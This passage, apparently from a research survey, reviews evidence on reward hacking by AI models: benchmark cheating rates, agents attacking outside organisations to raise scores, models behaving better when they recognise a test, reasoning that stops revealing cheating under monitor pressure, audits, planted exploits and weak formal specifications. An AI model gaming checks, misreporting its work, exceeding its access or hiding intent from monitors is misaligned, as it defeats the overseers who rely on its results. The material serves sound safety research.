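| Model | Solved correctly, hardest quarter of tasks | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
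| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |

The largest model took far fewer shortcuts than the smallest. But when GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, it solved more tasks and also took more shortcuts. Gaming can therefore rise or fall as capability increases, depending on whether the increase comes from model size or longer reasoning. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models take shortcuts only when they can't solve a task, and that longer reasoning gives a model more chance to find a shortcut.

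Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2026, also found mixed results. Cursor reported that more capable models generally game more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a test of how readily models exploit test cases, showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, more capable models generally gamed less. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set-up.

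Some newer models cheat much less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Any figures below that are not on the tracker's front page come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
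| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These estimates are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank among its neighbours is uncertain, but it is clearly far from the bottom of the table. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Even so, the differences are large enough to show that more capable models do not necessarily cheat more often. They do not show that capability itself reduces cheating, since developers have also changed how they train these models.

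A low cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks may also be a poor guide to the rate on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In the train experiment, too, GPT-5 mini at high effort took 70 percent of its shortcuts on the hardest quarter of tasks. If models cheat mainly when honest work fails, a more capable model will cheat less on an old benchmark simply because it can solve more of it, and may cheat more again when the tasks get harder.

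Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. Adding one line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7 percent. The same line cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment with a single scenario, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

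cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports similar evidence from Anthropic's own audits. Awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. Nobody has shown how much of Gray Swan's low rates this awareness explains, but it is a reason not to assume that those rates carry over to ordinary use.

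The count also depends on the instructions and on what an auditor looks for. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" in the instructions as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Some apparent cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague rule.

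Clear rules do not always prevent cheating. Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats* and judged that 37.1 percent of their passes involved cheating. Strict instructions, including a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning of automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under some of the added instructions. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found four cases of cheating across 40 cybersecurity tasks, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, but it counted only cases where models had looked up answers online.

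The frequency of gaming therefore shows no general trend with capability. Some of the newest models cheat much less in controlled tests, which is evidence about how those models behave on similar tasks. It doesn't support claims about harder tasks or about what a model does when nothing suggests a test. None of these comparisons tests whether there is a capability threshold of the kind Wang and Huang conjecture.

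### How much harm gaming does

A model that rarely cheats can still do serious damage when it does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other organisations. According to Rogero, they were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been given. Like the CoastRunners boat, the agents pursued a score by means nobody had permitted, but they harmed people outside the test. Earlier that month, OpenAI had discovered unauthorised activity by its agents, fixed the weaknesses they were exploiting, and continued the training.

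Pre-release tests of a later model gave no sign that the problem had passed. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated cybersecurity evaluations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so its results show what the model attempts, not what would succeed in use. They do not contradict Gray Swan's figure of 0.8 percent, which is for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on different tasks.

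Most recorded misbehaviour is much milder. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2 percent of the transcripts severe. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an automated classifier rated 3.4 percent severe and 40.7 percent harmless. Nobody has verified these complaints, and only 6 percent are labelled "reward hacking", so they are weak evidence about gaming.

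The worst known cases have become much more serious since the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points, but there is no comparable evidence that typical cases have. The worst cases also depend on how much access developers give their systems. The agent that attacked another company to raise its score could not have done so without a network connection.

### How elaborate gaming has become

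The most consistent evidence is that gaming becomes more sophisticated as systems become more capable. The CoastRunners program found its lagoon by trial and error and could not recognise that anyone wanted something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited errors in scoring code although they could tell that users would object, and that disavowed such strategies when asked. Rogero reports that in March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked one route to known solutions, their agents tried others.

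Rogero's account is a series of striking cases, and evaluators may find more of these now partly because they look harder. Newer agents also have tools that the boat program lacked. But controlled studies show some of the same development. In the train experiment, GPT-5 mini sometimes listed the eastbound trains openly, while the larger GPT-5 in one case wrote its list as a general rule, which would have been much harder for a person skimming the answers to spot.

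More elaborate gaming can also make the measured frequency too low. When peralice first looked at the few Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

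## Finding gaming when the reward check is blind to it

A rising reward does not show whether a model is producing more correct responses or more errors that the reward check accepts. Moya and colleagues work out when training increases these accepted errors at the expense of correct responses. They also prove that training records cannot reliably reveal this shift, so finding such errors takes information from outside training.

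### When reward rises and correctness falls

Every response is correct, an accepted error, or rejected. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let q, the *hacked share*, be the fraction of accepted responses that are errors. If the verifier accepts every correct response, a response is correct with probability p(1 − q).

Training raises p, which helps correctness, but it may also raise q, which hurts it. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

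p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses.

Suppose the probability of a correct response falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while the probability of an accepted error rises from 0.10 to 0.45. Reward then rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 25 to about 64 percent. Higher acceptance adds about 0.17 to the probability of a correct response, and the shift towards errors subtracts about 0.22, for a net loss of 0.05.

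A growing hacked share alone does not count as reward hacking. If correct responses had instead risen from 0.30 to 0.40 and accepted errors from 0.10 to 0.30, the hacked share would still have grown, to 43 percent, but the model would have been right more often than before.

### What pushes a model towards accepted errors

Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters in the direction that raises p fastest. Each group of responses also has its own direction, the one that raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Call these directions C for correct responses, E for accepted errors and R for rejected responses. The hacked share grows exactly when

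(E − C) · (C − R) + q |E − C|² > 0

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions are less than a right angle apart. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. For example, a model that learns to pay more attention to the visible tests may get more programs right but also become more likely to write code that works only on those tests. When leakage is negative, it holds errors back.

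The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, and a fraction q of what it accepts is wrong. The larger q is, the harder training pushes towards more such errors.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a small simulation where they could calculate everything exactly. They started leakage at −1 and hack bias at four times q, and varied only the initial hacked share.

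| Hacked share at start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |

Reward rose in all three cases. In the middle case, the hacked share grew from the start, but at first the gain from higher acceptance outweighed this. Changing only the rejected responses also changed the outcome. With the hacked share again starting at 30 percent, correctness rose throughout when leakage started at −3, but began to fall early when leakage started at +1. The initial number of accepted errors is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will end up gaming its verifier.

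### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run cannot show whether the model is producing incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, response and reward, the model's parameters at every step, and anything that can be computed from these. They assume that the verifier stays the same and never rejects a correct response, and that nobody has any other knowledge of which responses are correct.

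The proof compares two imaginary worlds.

1. Both worlds have the same model, prompts and verifier. In the first world, every accepted response is correct. In the second, some accepted responses are errors.
2. Training starts in both worlds with the same random choices. The model therefore gets the same prompt and writes the same response. The verifier is the same, so it gives the same reward, and training changes the model in the same way.
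3. The next step begins from identical models and identical records, so the records remain identical however long training continues.
4. An alarm based on the record must go off in both worlds or in neither. It is either a false alarm in the first world or a missed detection in the second.

Even if the random choices differ between the worlds, the records have the same probability distribution, so an alarm detects errors in the second world exactly as often as it goes off by mistake in the first.

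Even if the developer knew that errors existed, they would not know which responses were wrong. In a third world, every accepted response that was correct in the second is an error, and every error is correct. The record is again the same. Any method that labels a response from the record is therefore right about it in one of these two worlds and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them it mislabels at least half of the accepted responses.

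The reversal also means that no correction to training is guaranteed to reduce errors and spare correct responses. In the second world, such a correction has to make one group of responses less likely without making the other less likely. In the third world, the two groups are swapped. Since the record is the same in both worlds, the correction is too, so it must fail in at least one of them.

Some of these worlds are absurd, such as one where "5" is the right answer to 2 + 2. Anyone who reads the responses can rule those out, and Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may work well on a particular task. But such a monitor relies on knowledge of the task that the rewards do not contain and that more data from the same verifier would not supply.

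A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't supply it either. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved, is at most 0.02, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most 0.10. That limits the damage, but accepted errors could still become more likely. The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues is stronger because it relies on outside information, a known correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

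Relaxing the assumption about false rejections does not help, because it only adds possible worlds. Changing the verifier can help, because tests that developers add during training may provide information about correctness that the old tests did not.

### What audits add

An *audit* determines whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to find errors and steer training away from them. Correct responses and errors depend on the same parameters, so making errors less likely may make correct responses less likely too. Their method, *projected audit correction*, removes the part of the correction that would slow the growth of acceptance. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so any probability the correction takes from errors then goes to correct responses.

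The test used a small language model that had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last pair was right, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 2.2% |
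| With correction, auditing every accepted response | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With correction, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% |

All three training runs looked equally successful on acceptance alone. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

The audits mattered more than the projection. A plain correction, which made audited errors less likely, reached 98.4 percent correctness when all responses were audited and 96.1 percent when a quarter were. The projected version got there sooner, with 85.0 percent correct after five rounds compared with 65.6 percent for the plain correction. The formal guarantee is narrower than these results because it requires the audits to cover every error the model produces. Partial auditing worked here, but the audited responses were chosen at random and their labels were always right.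 Errors could keep growing in any kind of response that auditors could never check.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses random audits to change the reward directly. Suppose each accepted response gets a reward of 1, and a stronger verifier audits a random tenth of accepted responses and changes the reward for any error it catches to −9. On average, nine in ten accepted errors get 1 and the tenth gets −9, so the expected reward for an error is 0, the same as if every accepted response were audited and every error got 0. This assumes that the stronger verifier is reliable and that its mistakes don't depend on what the model has learned, which would fail if the model learned to get past both verifiers.

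Audits can also reveal gaming during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to score the model's answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint. When the reward came from one small language model fine-tuned to check answers, it diverged from GPT-4o's scores after about 450 training steps. The two stayed close with the other verifiers tested.

An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one of the researchers checked 177 of a model's answers by hand, including 101 that the verifier had accepted, and found no evidence of gaming. Even if all 101 had been correct, a random sample of that size would only rule out a hacked share above about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. It also would not show what further training might do.

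### An audit of near-perfect proofs

A training run at the AI company MiniMax shows how far a model's grades can diverge from the correctness of its work. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model from its M2 series to write competition proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A proof checker cannot verify such proofs, so a language model graded them against a rubric. The training figures looked good for several hundred steps.

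MiniMax's own post about the work, *MaxProof*, compares these grades with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but at most 0.3 from the independent scorer rose from about 2.9 to 8.0 percent. According to *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the technical report, MiniMax gave an outside examiner 30 proofs with an average grade of 0.99, and the examiner found 17 percent of them correct and a third outright wrong.

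The podcast is a weaker source than the company's own account, but the figures are compatible. The rise to 8 percent covers all the model's proofs and counts only extreme disagreements, while the 30 proofs all had near-perfect grades. Thirty is a small sample, but if MiniMax chose the proofs at random, finding only 5 correct makes it unlikely that as many as 35 percent of such proofs were correct.

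The model's style had changed as well. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from about 10 to 90 percent, and phrases such as "it can be shown" appeared in place of the hard steps. MiniMax built a dashboard to track nine such warning signals. Most of them come from the training record, and Moya and colleagues' result implies that such signals cannot establish gaming on their own. The changes in length and format could also have accompanied better proofs, so it took the independent scorer and people who read the mathematics to show that the proofs had not improved.

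For its next model, MiniMax removed standard formatting before grading, used three differently configured judges, and took the lowest of their scores as the reward. A flawed proof now scores well only if all three judges miss the error, but one judge's mistake is enough to fail a good proof. Chen and colleagues accept the wrongful rejections because each usually loses only that candidate, whereas training amplifies a flawed proof that earns a high score. Someone still has to audit the stricter system, because it is also a reward verifier.

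### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a verifier before they train anything on it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this for a task whose true score can be computed exactly. A list of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model has to state the decision and name the features behind it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each case.

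The true score rewards an explanation for naming the features that matter and penalizes it for naming others. The researchers then built flawed verifiers, including one that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. An explanation that names three features that determine the decision and five irrelevant ones gets full marks from this verifier, but a true score of only about 0.55.

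Before training, the researchers gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations and measured its *selection error*, the probability that the verifier scores the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. Then they trained a four-billion-parameter model against each verifier. The true score was 0.731 at the start of training.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Verifier's score after training | True score after training |
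|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Naming the features that matter, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the second and third rows, the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a monitor that tracked only length, which is one of MiniMax's signals, would have missed the change.

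The verifier in the last row had the largest selection error but did less damage. It gave nearly every response full marks, so in 137 of 150 training steps the model had nothing to learn from. Selection error alone is therefore a poor guide to gaming. Arunkumar and colleagues also looked at whether a verifier tends to score explanations too high or too low, and how often its reward hits the maximum. Together these predicted the kind of failure but not its size. In all ten replication runs, training on the second verifier in the table led to a lower true score than training on the true score itself, but the difference varied between set-ups.

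This method needs a way to compute the true score, at least for the prepared examples, and most tasks do not have one. The researchers say that verifiers for mathematics and code are already exact, but the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected show otherwise.

### Planting exploits

Another approach is to leave a tempting shortcut in a task and record whether the model takes it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave each of 89 programming tasks a folder containing the solution and the tests. A note in the folder said that nobody should explore it, and software logged any access to the planted files. They ran five models with different instructions.

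| Model | No added instruction | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is probably the most useful for developers, because they can tell a model not to cheat even when they haven't found the loophole it might use. The general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but the rate went up for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

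The log doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the model's behaviour, but it only covers the planted files, so Roth and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on reward hacking. But they aren't strict lower bounds, because opening a file is not always reward hacking. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them, so the user could decide whether it mattered.

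How often a model uses one exploit is also a poor guide to how often it uses others. Four of these models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the task's description, but on at most 2 percent in another test, EvilGenie. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, an earlier study by Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), found similar differences within a single set of games. GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing the hidden solution, but it exploited a planted programming bug in 28 percent of runs.

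### When the written reasoning stops showing it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the result. In one of the planted-exploit runs, GLM-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that an instruction not to read the files might still allow running them. The reasoning is useful only while it reflects what the model does, and training can change whether it does.

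Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it meant to. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less. The researchers therefore recommend that developers avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to models' written reasoning.

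### Behaviour that tests cannot tell apart

An audit can determine whether a response is correct, but only if someone collects that response. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers models that behave differently when they see signs of a test. Suppose one model never cheats and another cheats only when it sees no such signs. Both produce the same results in every test they can recognise, so no analysis of those results can distinguish them, even if every label is correct.

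Santos-Grueiro built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation, and less reliably when the prompt only implied it. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how common such models are. Claude Fable 5.2's lower cheating rate in a labelled benchmark is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

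The result depends on the model having some way to tell tests from ordinary use. Developers can make this harder by auditing a random sample of ordinary work after the model has finished it, because the model cannot tell while working which work they will check. Such audits find gaming only after it has happened, and they can easily miss it if it is rare. Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators cannot rely on behaviour in tests alone and also need evidence about a model's internal workings.

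## Writing a specification that the wrong program cannot satisfy

A proof covers every input, so a program cannot pass by behaving well only when somebody is testing it. But it can still pass by meeting a specification that requires too little. Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty array of natural numbers, and writes this in Dafny:

```
method Max(numbers: array<nat>) returns (m: nat)
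  requires numbers.Length != 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < numbers.Length ==> numbers[i] <= m
```

The "requires" line is a *precondition*, which limits the inputs the program has to handle. The "ensures" line is a *postcondition*, in this case that m is at least as large as every element.

A specification for finding the largest element in an array of natural numbers might require only that the result be at least as large as every element. The sum also meets this requirement for every input, because natural numbers are never negative. A sound verifier can therefore correctly certify a program that adds up the array, even though it returns 8 for [3, 1, 4] instead of 4.

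The developer left out a clause:

```
  ensures m in numbers[..]
```

The new clause requires m to occur in the array. Since 8 does not occur in [3, 1, 4], the summing program no longer meets the specification. This clause would not be enough alone, because a program that always returned the first element would satisfy it. Together, the two clauses allow only one result for each array. Suppose m and n both satisfy them. Then n is at least as large as every element, and m is an element, so n ≥ m. The same argument with the names swapped gives m ≥ n, so the two are equal.

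### What models learn from weak specifications

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 whenever its program verifies against the weak version of Max. It writes and proves the correct program in 90 percent of its attempts and fails to finish the proof in the rest, so its average reward is 0.9. If it switches to the summing program and always finishes the proof, its average reward rises to 1. This is reward hacking even though every proof is correct, because the programs almost never return the right answer.

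Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes similar behaviour in a real training run. A seven-billion-parameter model had to fill in Dafny programs for given specifications. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It received nothing if the model had changed the specification or made Dafny skip the proof. On 265 tasks outside the training set, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

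Tan then read some of the programs. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it.

Calling the helper is less clearly gaming than returning 0, because the program gives the right answer. It defeats the purpose only if the developer wanted the model to learn to work out the algorithm. Marking the helper as "ghost" code, which Dafny uses in proofs but never runs, would block the call, but the model could still copy the formula.

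Tan inspected only the five tasks whose programs the run had logged, so the thesis does not show how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks from a wider benchmark and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, did not reveal too much and were not trivial. On these, reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from 0.581 doesn't show how much reward came from gaming either, because the filter also removed easy tasks. A later run solved 31.1 percent of the filtered test tasks, but it used a 30-billion-parameter model with up to four attempts per task, so the gain over 9.7 percent can't be credited to the training method alone.

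Tan's reward gave nothing to programs that altered the specification. Ma and colleagues' training system punishes this more heavily. A complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only after altering the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. The system also fixes in advance the list of things to prove, so a model earns nothing for proving trivial claims it added.

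These rules make it pointless for a model to weaken a good specification, but they don't fix one that was weak from the start. If the task came with the weak version of Max, the summing program would get the top score. Ma and colleagues describe the given specification as "the only statement of what the program is for".

On SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on repairs to real software, the model produced verified programs for all the test tasks. In a separate setting, where it also had to write the actual repair, 72.5 percent of the repairs passed the project's own tests. The proofs concern a separate program that models the required behaviour, so some of the failures may come from differences between that program and the real code.

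### Weak specifications in verified systems

Experts also write weak specifications. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found specification bugs in all six verified systems it examined, ten bugs in total.

| System | Bugs | Problem with the specification |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK, an encryption library | 2 | Encryption and decryption could return a single zero byte for any input |
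| TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | One method could ignore its input, and another could fill in part of its output arbitrarily |
| Eth2.0, a specification of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | A method could fill in part of its output arbitrarily |
| QBFT, a protocol for reaching agreement on a blockchain | 3 | The rules for the protocol's members, including attackers, were too strict in one place and too loose in two |
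| Distributed Validator, a protocol for Ethereum | 1 | The rules were too vague about what an attacker could create |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Two operations could return an error every time |

An automatic check found the first five bugs by raising a warning when a specification's postconditions leave out the input or part of the output. The check is quick, but it would miss the problem with Max, whose weak postcondition mentions both the array and the result.

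Small hand-written proofs exposed the three QBFT bugs. A tester picks an input and a wrong output, such as [3, 1, 4] and 8, and tries to prove that the specification rejects the pair. This proof fails for the weak version of Max. The tester can then confirm the bug by proving that the specification accepts the pair. The bugs in QBFT had masked one another, so the system's safety proof failed when Goldweber and colleagues corrected the rule that restricted attackers too much.

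They found the last two bugs by making small changes to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, and checking whether the program still verified. If the program meets a stricter specification, the original required less than the program does. A person must then decide whether that matters. Across all their tests, including some with planted bugs, programs still verified after 61 such changes, and the researchers judged 13 of these to be false alarms.

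For the five bugs found automatically, the existing programs appeared correct, but somebody could replace the encryption method with one that returned a zero byte and the proof would still pass. A programmer trying to encrypt data is unlikely to write that, but rewarding a model for passing the verifier does nothing to discourage it. A gap that has done no harm in software written by people may therefore do harm once a model is trained against the verifier.

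### Proving that a specification is weak or strong

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) replaces opinions about a specification with certificates. It calls a specification *strong* if at least one input satisfies its precondition and it allows exactly one output for each such input. A specification is *weak* if it allows more than one output for some input.

A certificate of weakness is a second program that meets the same specification, together with an input on which the two programs differ. For the weak version of Max, the summing program and the array [3, 1, 4] would work, because the summing program returns 8 and the other returns 4. To certify strength, the tool generates a small program that calls the method twice on the same input, and has Dafny prove that the results are equal. Since Dafny uses only the specification of a called method, this proof can succeed only if the specification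 allows only one result for each input. With both clauses, Max passes because each result must be at least as large as the other.

The tool certified 91.3 percent of 3,910 Dafny methods automatically. Silva and colleagues completed four more by hand, and a Claude agent completed the remaining 336 for about $90. The agent's certificates went through the same validator as the others, so nobody has to trust the agent. In all, 3,323 of the specifications were weak. That figure is little guide to ordinary verified software, because the larger of the study's two benchmarks includes specifications deliberately weakened using a language model.

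Both benchmarks contain weak specifications that were labeled "strong". Among the larger benchmark's single-method files, 252 of the 359 specifications with that label were weak. One, for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative. People labeled the smaller benchmark and did much better than the language model that labeled the larger one, but 19 of the 185 specifications they called strong were still weak.

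### Rewarding stronger specifications

Developers also train models to write specifications for existing programs, and a model can game its reward by writing weak specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) first rewarded specifications that compiled and that Dafny could prove true of the program. The model learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove. Dafny verified more of its specifications, but fewer were as strong as the reference specifications in the dataset.

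Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for matching or exceeding the reference, which requires two proofs:

1. The new precondition accepts every input that the reference accepts.
2. For those inputs, any output that satisfies the new postcondition also satisfies the reference postcondition.

If the reference for Max contained both clauses, the weak version would fail the second test, because 8 satisfies the weak postcondition but not the reference. With this reward, the specifications stopped getting weaker, but slightly fewer of them were verified. If the reference itself were weak, however, a specification that matched it would still earn the full reward.

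*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches a list for a name. The reference specification requires only that if the program reports a match, one exists, so a program that always reports "not found" would satisfy it. A model trained with Re:Form's kind of reward added a rule to the specification for the first item in the list and earned the full reward, although the specification still allowed the program to miss later matches.

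SpecRL instead measures how many wrong outputs a specification rejects. It runs the existing program on some inputs and has a language model suggest plausible wrong outputs. For a program that finds the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], these include 14 (the sum), 100, and 3 (a smaller element). The weak version of Max rejects only 3, while the version with both clauses rejects all of them. Half of the reward depends on the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects, and a specification can earn this half only if it verifies.

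That last condition is needed because a specification that rejects every output, right or wrong, would otherwise look perfectly strong. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification and the requirement to verify, a small model's specifications rejected more wrong outputs, but fewer of the specifications verified than before reinforcement learning.

On a test set of longer programs, with eight attempts per program, training with the full reward raised the share of programs for which a seven-billion-parameter model produced verified specifications from 11.2 to 16.8 percent. Its rejection rate for wrong outputs rose from 21.4 to 27.0 percent. These gains are modest, and the paper's headline figure of a 50 percent gain in verification is relative to the low starting rate. Even a specification that rejects every listed wrong output may accept an unlisted one.

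### Theorem statements can be wrong too

In mathematics, the theorem statement is the specification. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five benchmarks that measure how well AI systems prove theorems in Lean. Automatic checks on 13 versions of these benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems, raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with machine-checkable evidence of a fault. These totals count some faults more than once because the versions share problems. Of the 398, 199 were unproved axioms in one benchmark.

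Some faults in a formal statement make the problem easier. One exercise asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but its Lean version omits the equality cases. The AI system Aristotle solved a weaker formulation of Erdős Problem 124 than Paul Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Another problem had assumptions that contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. The same could happen to Max if its precondition required the array to be both empty and non-empty. Every program would then meet the specification, because no input would satisfy the precondition.

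Other faults make a problem impossible. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, for example, so a careless translation can turn a true statement into a false one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 faulty problems that could not be proved and corrected them. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, and after the corrections they solved three and two. Faults can therefore lower a benchmark score as well as raise it. (Bugs in the proof checker are a separate problem.)

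The researchers also had language models look for differences between the original problems and their Lean versions. GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the known errors in a test set, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. It can therefore help choose which statements an expert should read, but it can't replace the expert.

### Why nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention

A computer can check a program against a specification by running the program or reasoning about its code. It can also compare two specifications by trying to prove that one implies the other. Both comparisons require each side to be written in a formal language, so a computer cannot check a specification against an intention that exists only in someone's head. Writing the intention down produces another specification, which may also leave something out.

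A reference program therefore helps only if it is correct. Suppose the developer's program for Max already adds up the array. SpecRL would record 8 as the correct output for [3, 1, 4] and could use 4 as an incorrect output. It would then reward the specification "the result is the sum", which accurately describes the program.

A strong specification can also describe the wrong task. "The result is the smallest element" is strong, because each array has only one smallest element. In the human-labelled benchmark, Silva and colleagues found a specification that allowed only one output for each input, but not the output the task description called for.

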